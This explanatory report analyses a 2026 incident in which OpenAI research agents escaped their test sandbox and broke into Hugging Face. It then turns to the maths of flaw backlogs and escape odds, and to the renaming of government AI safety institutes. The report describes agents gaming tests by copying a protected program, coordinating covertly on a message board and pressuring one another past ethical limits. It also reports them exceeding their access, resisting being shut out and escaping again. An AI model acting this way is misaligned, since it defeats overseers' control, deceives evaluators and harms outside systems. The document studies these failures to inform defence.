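The flaws were real and numerous, which is the strongest evidence for the engineering view. OpenAI says the monitoring system it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The company made that estimate after the breach, when it knew what to look for, but even a less effective monitor might have been enough. In IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), security practitioners stress the gaps in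 OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Their reading fits the June alert particularly well, because somebody saw the activity and decided to let it continue.

The evidence of haste is weaker. OpenAI finished its emergency repairs on 6 July and resumed testing the next day. Some staff already knew about the message board, but the people leading the response didn't understand its importance. A longer pause would have given the two groups more time to share what they knew. But the company hasn't explained why it restarted so soon, and nobody has shown that a deadline or a competitor was the reason. Poor communication could have caused the same mistake without any hurry.

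Scale made a clearer difference. Hundreds of agents shared what they learned on a message board, and some risked ruining their own task to help the others. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even if it ran for a long time. Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% quickly joined in. The effect resembles a ζ above 1 in the model of transition risk, where danger grows more than proportionally with the number of systems running at once. Nobody has repeated the test with fewer agents, so the size of the effect is unknown.

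Learned behaviour explains why the agents used the flaws. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication both became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent that was supposed to recreate a program broke into a part of its test that held the program and copied it. Training rewarded the result, which made the behaviour more likely. Impossible tasks are also hard to avoid in training at this scale, because software breaks or a setting is wrong and nobody can check every task by hand. Scale can therefore contribute to bad behaviour as well as multiply its effects.

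Other agents called the attack unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from moving private data. Some raised doubts but carried on when another agent told them to. The models had evidently learned some limits, but a group of agents could override them.

### Two readings of the same attack

Amodei and the Breakthrough Journal essay agree on most of the facts. Amodei says that almost no harm resulted, and the essay accepts that training had rewarded cheating and that AI brings real dangers. They differ in what they assume about future systems. Amodei imagines more capable agents that still behave as they did in July, which leads him to worry about a botnet that takes over the internet. The essay considers capable models running with the safeguards that companies use in their commercial products.

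In the essay's favour, safeguards make a large difference. When OpenAI later reran the hacking test with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding systems fell, in some cases by more than a factor of 100. The July agents ran without those protections because OpenAI wanted to measure what the models could do. The essay also says there is no clear evidence of dangerous misalignment in commercially released models with reasonable safeguards. The July attack doesn't contradict that, because although GPT-5.6 Sol is a public model, its protections against hacking were off.

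If AI systems ran 100 times as often, a hundredfold reduction in security failures per run would leave the total number of failures unchanged. The outcome would then depend on whether other defences stopped each attempted attack.

Companies also have to turn some safeguards off to find out what a new model can do, so the conditions of July will recur each time they test a stronger model. Users of stolen or open models can keep the safeguards off permanently, and OpenAI expects many other models, including open ones, to reach comparable abilities soon.

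The essay is less persuasive when it calls misalignment an incoherent concept. It objects that people apply the term both to a model that obeys a request for a bioweapon and to one that disobeys an instruction not to cheat. The complaint about loose usage is fair, and people do disagree about whose values AI should follow. But in this case the instructions allowed only one way to solve each task, and many agents wrote that what they were doing was out of bounds. Calling that behavior misaligned doesn't require a complete theory of human values.

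Amodei's reading also has a gap, because he assumes that agents will become more capable while their behaviour stays about as bad. OpenAI is now training its models to stop when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. If that works, behaviour could improve along with capability, but if it teaches models to hide their cheating, their behaviour will be worse than Amodei assumes. The July attack can't show which will happen, because it involved one set of models after one course of training.

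Of the four accounts, the engineering view best explains how the agents got out, and the early-sign view best explains why they tried. The evidence partly supports the idea that flaws are the path to catastrophe. The agents gained access, shared resources and resisted some attempts to shut them out, but keeping control was not their goal. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers said that better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. That seems right, because a security measure only has to be missing once for an agent to get out.

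### Why repairs may not lower the total

Repairing a flaw removes one danger, but new deployments bring new flaws. The number of open flaws changes each month by

new open flaws = deployments × flaws per deployment − repairs

Suppose, using invented numbers, that organisations make 1,000 deployments a month with two flaws each and repair 1,500 flaws a month. The number of open flaws would grow by 500 a month, or 6,000 in a year. The repair teams would fix 18,000 flaws that year and might reasonably feel that they were making progress.

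Any one of three changes would stop the backlog from growing. Developers could reduce the flaws in each deployment from 2 to 1.5, repair teams could fix 2,000 flaws a month instead of 1,500, or organisations could make 750 deployments a month instead of 1,000. If the number of deployments doubled and repair capacity stayed the same, the backlog would grow five times as fast, by 2,500 flaws a month instead of 500.

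The backlog wouldn't grow forever, because organisations eventually replace old systems, and the flaws in those systems go with them. If replacement removed 5% of the open flaws each month, the backlog would level off at 10,000, when the number removed each month equalled the 500 being added. If deployment were twice as fast, it would level off at 50,000.

Counting flaws can also mislead. If only 20 of the 2,000 new flaws each month were dangerous and teams always repaired those first, the backlog could grow without adding much risk. Most security teams try to work this way, but they can miss flaws that look minor individually and are dangerous in combination. In the July attack, the agents combined several weaknesses and some leaked passwords into a route that none of them provided alone. OpenAI warns in its technical report that someone who assesses each weakness separately may not notice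 such routes.

Repairs help even less when an agent is looking for a way out. Suppose a sandbox has ten unknown weaknesses and the agents in a test have an independent 10% chance of finding each one. They then have a 65% chance of finding at least one. Repairing one weakness lowers that chance only to 61%, and repairing five lowers it to 41%. If better training made agents look for a way out in only half of the tests, the chance would fall to 33% without any repairs. In July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, much like the first repair in this example, and agents found another within days.

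Repairs are still worthwhile. Fixing all ten weaknesses would reduce the chance to zero, and engineers can sometimes remove a whole class of flaws at once. They can also layer safeguards. If three independent safeguards each miss one attack in ten, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all three. But this calculation holds only if the safeguards fail independently. In July, OpenAI's commercial instructions, its automatic review of agents' actions and its protections against hacking were all absent because the agents were taking part in an internal test.

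Later events support both sides. OpenAI repaired the package service and eventually removed it from the research environment, so that route is closed. But the September escape and the pause that followed revealed more weaknesses. The company was finding flaws faster than before, which is good, but nobody outside it can tell whether the number remaining is rising or falling.

### From safety to security in government

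Governments have shifted their attention towards problems that security teams know how to measure. Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers said it would concentrate on serious risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The United States followed on 3 June 2025, when its AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* reported that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. About a year later, NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of its AI consortium of around 280 members. FedScoop's *NIST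 AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported that the renamed consortium still has groups for risks and impacts and for chemical and biological security.

In September 2026 President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). CAISI has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

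The remit of NIST's AI center still covers several routes to catastrophe. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists voluntary agreements with developers, tests of capabilities that could threaten national security, and searches for hidden backdoors in foreign systems. The tests are to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes a June order that has a similar emphasis and directs agencies to prioritize defending military and civilian government computers.

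This work has practical value. The British and American institutes joined Gray Swan and several AI companies in a large public competition to hijack agents. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that each company received the attacks that had worked on its own models, and both institutes received the full set. A company testing alone would have faced less varied attackers and could not have compared its results with its rivals'. CAISI has also published research on agents that cheat in evaluations, the behaviour that led to the July attack, so a body concerned with security can still study learned behaviour.

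Critics still think something was lost when the American institute changed its name. Carvao (2025) wrote that the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". The word "demonstrable" shows what this could mean in practice. A laboratory can demonstrate that a model helps with a cyberattack, but it can't demonstrate in advance that thousands of hospitals will fail together because they chose the same model, or that people will lose the skills they would need to manage without AI. Those risks depend on how widely and quickly people adopt the technology, so an institute that tests one model at a time is badly placed to see them.

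CAISI also has the job of opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad and securing American dominance of international standards. These duties may make it awkward for CAISI to publish bad news about an American model. The US Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power, which is partly why Congress split it up in 1974. CAISI's conflict is milder because its agreements with companies are voluntary and it has no regulatory power to misuse.

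The names are weak evidence of whether security has crowded out the larger question. Settling that would take figures for staff and spending before and after the changes, but critics have mostly relied on the institutes' stated aims. OpenAI's response to the July attack suggests that alarm about a breach can instead draw attention to its deeper causes, at least while people remember it. The company paused training, moved staff to safety and alignment as well as security, and changed how it trains its models.
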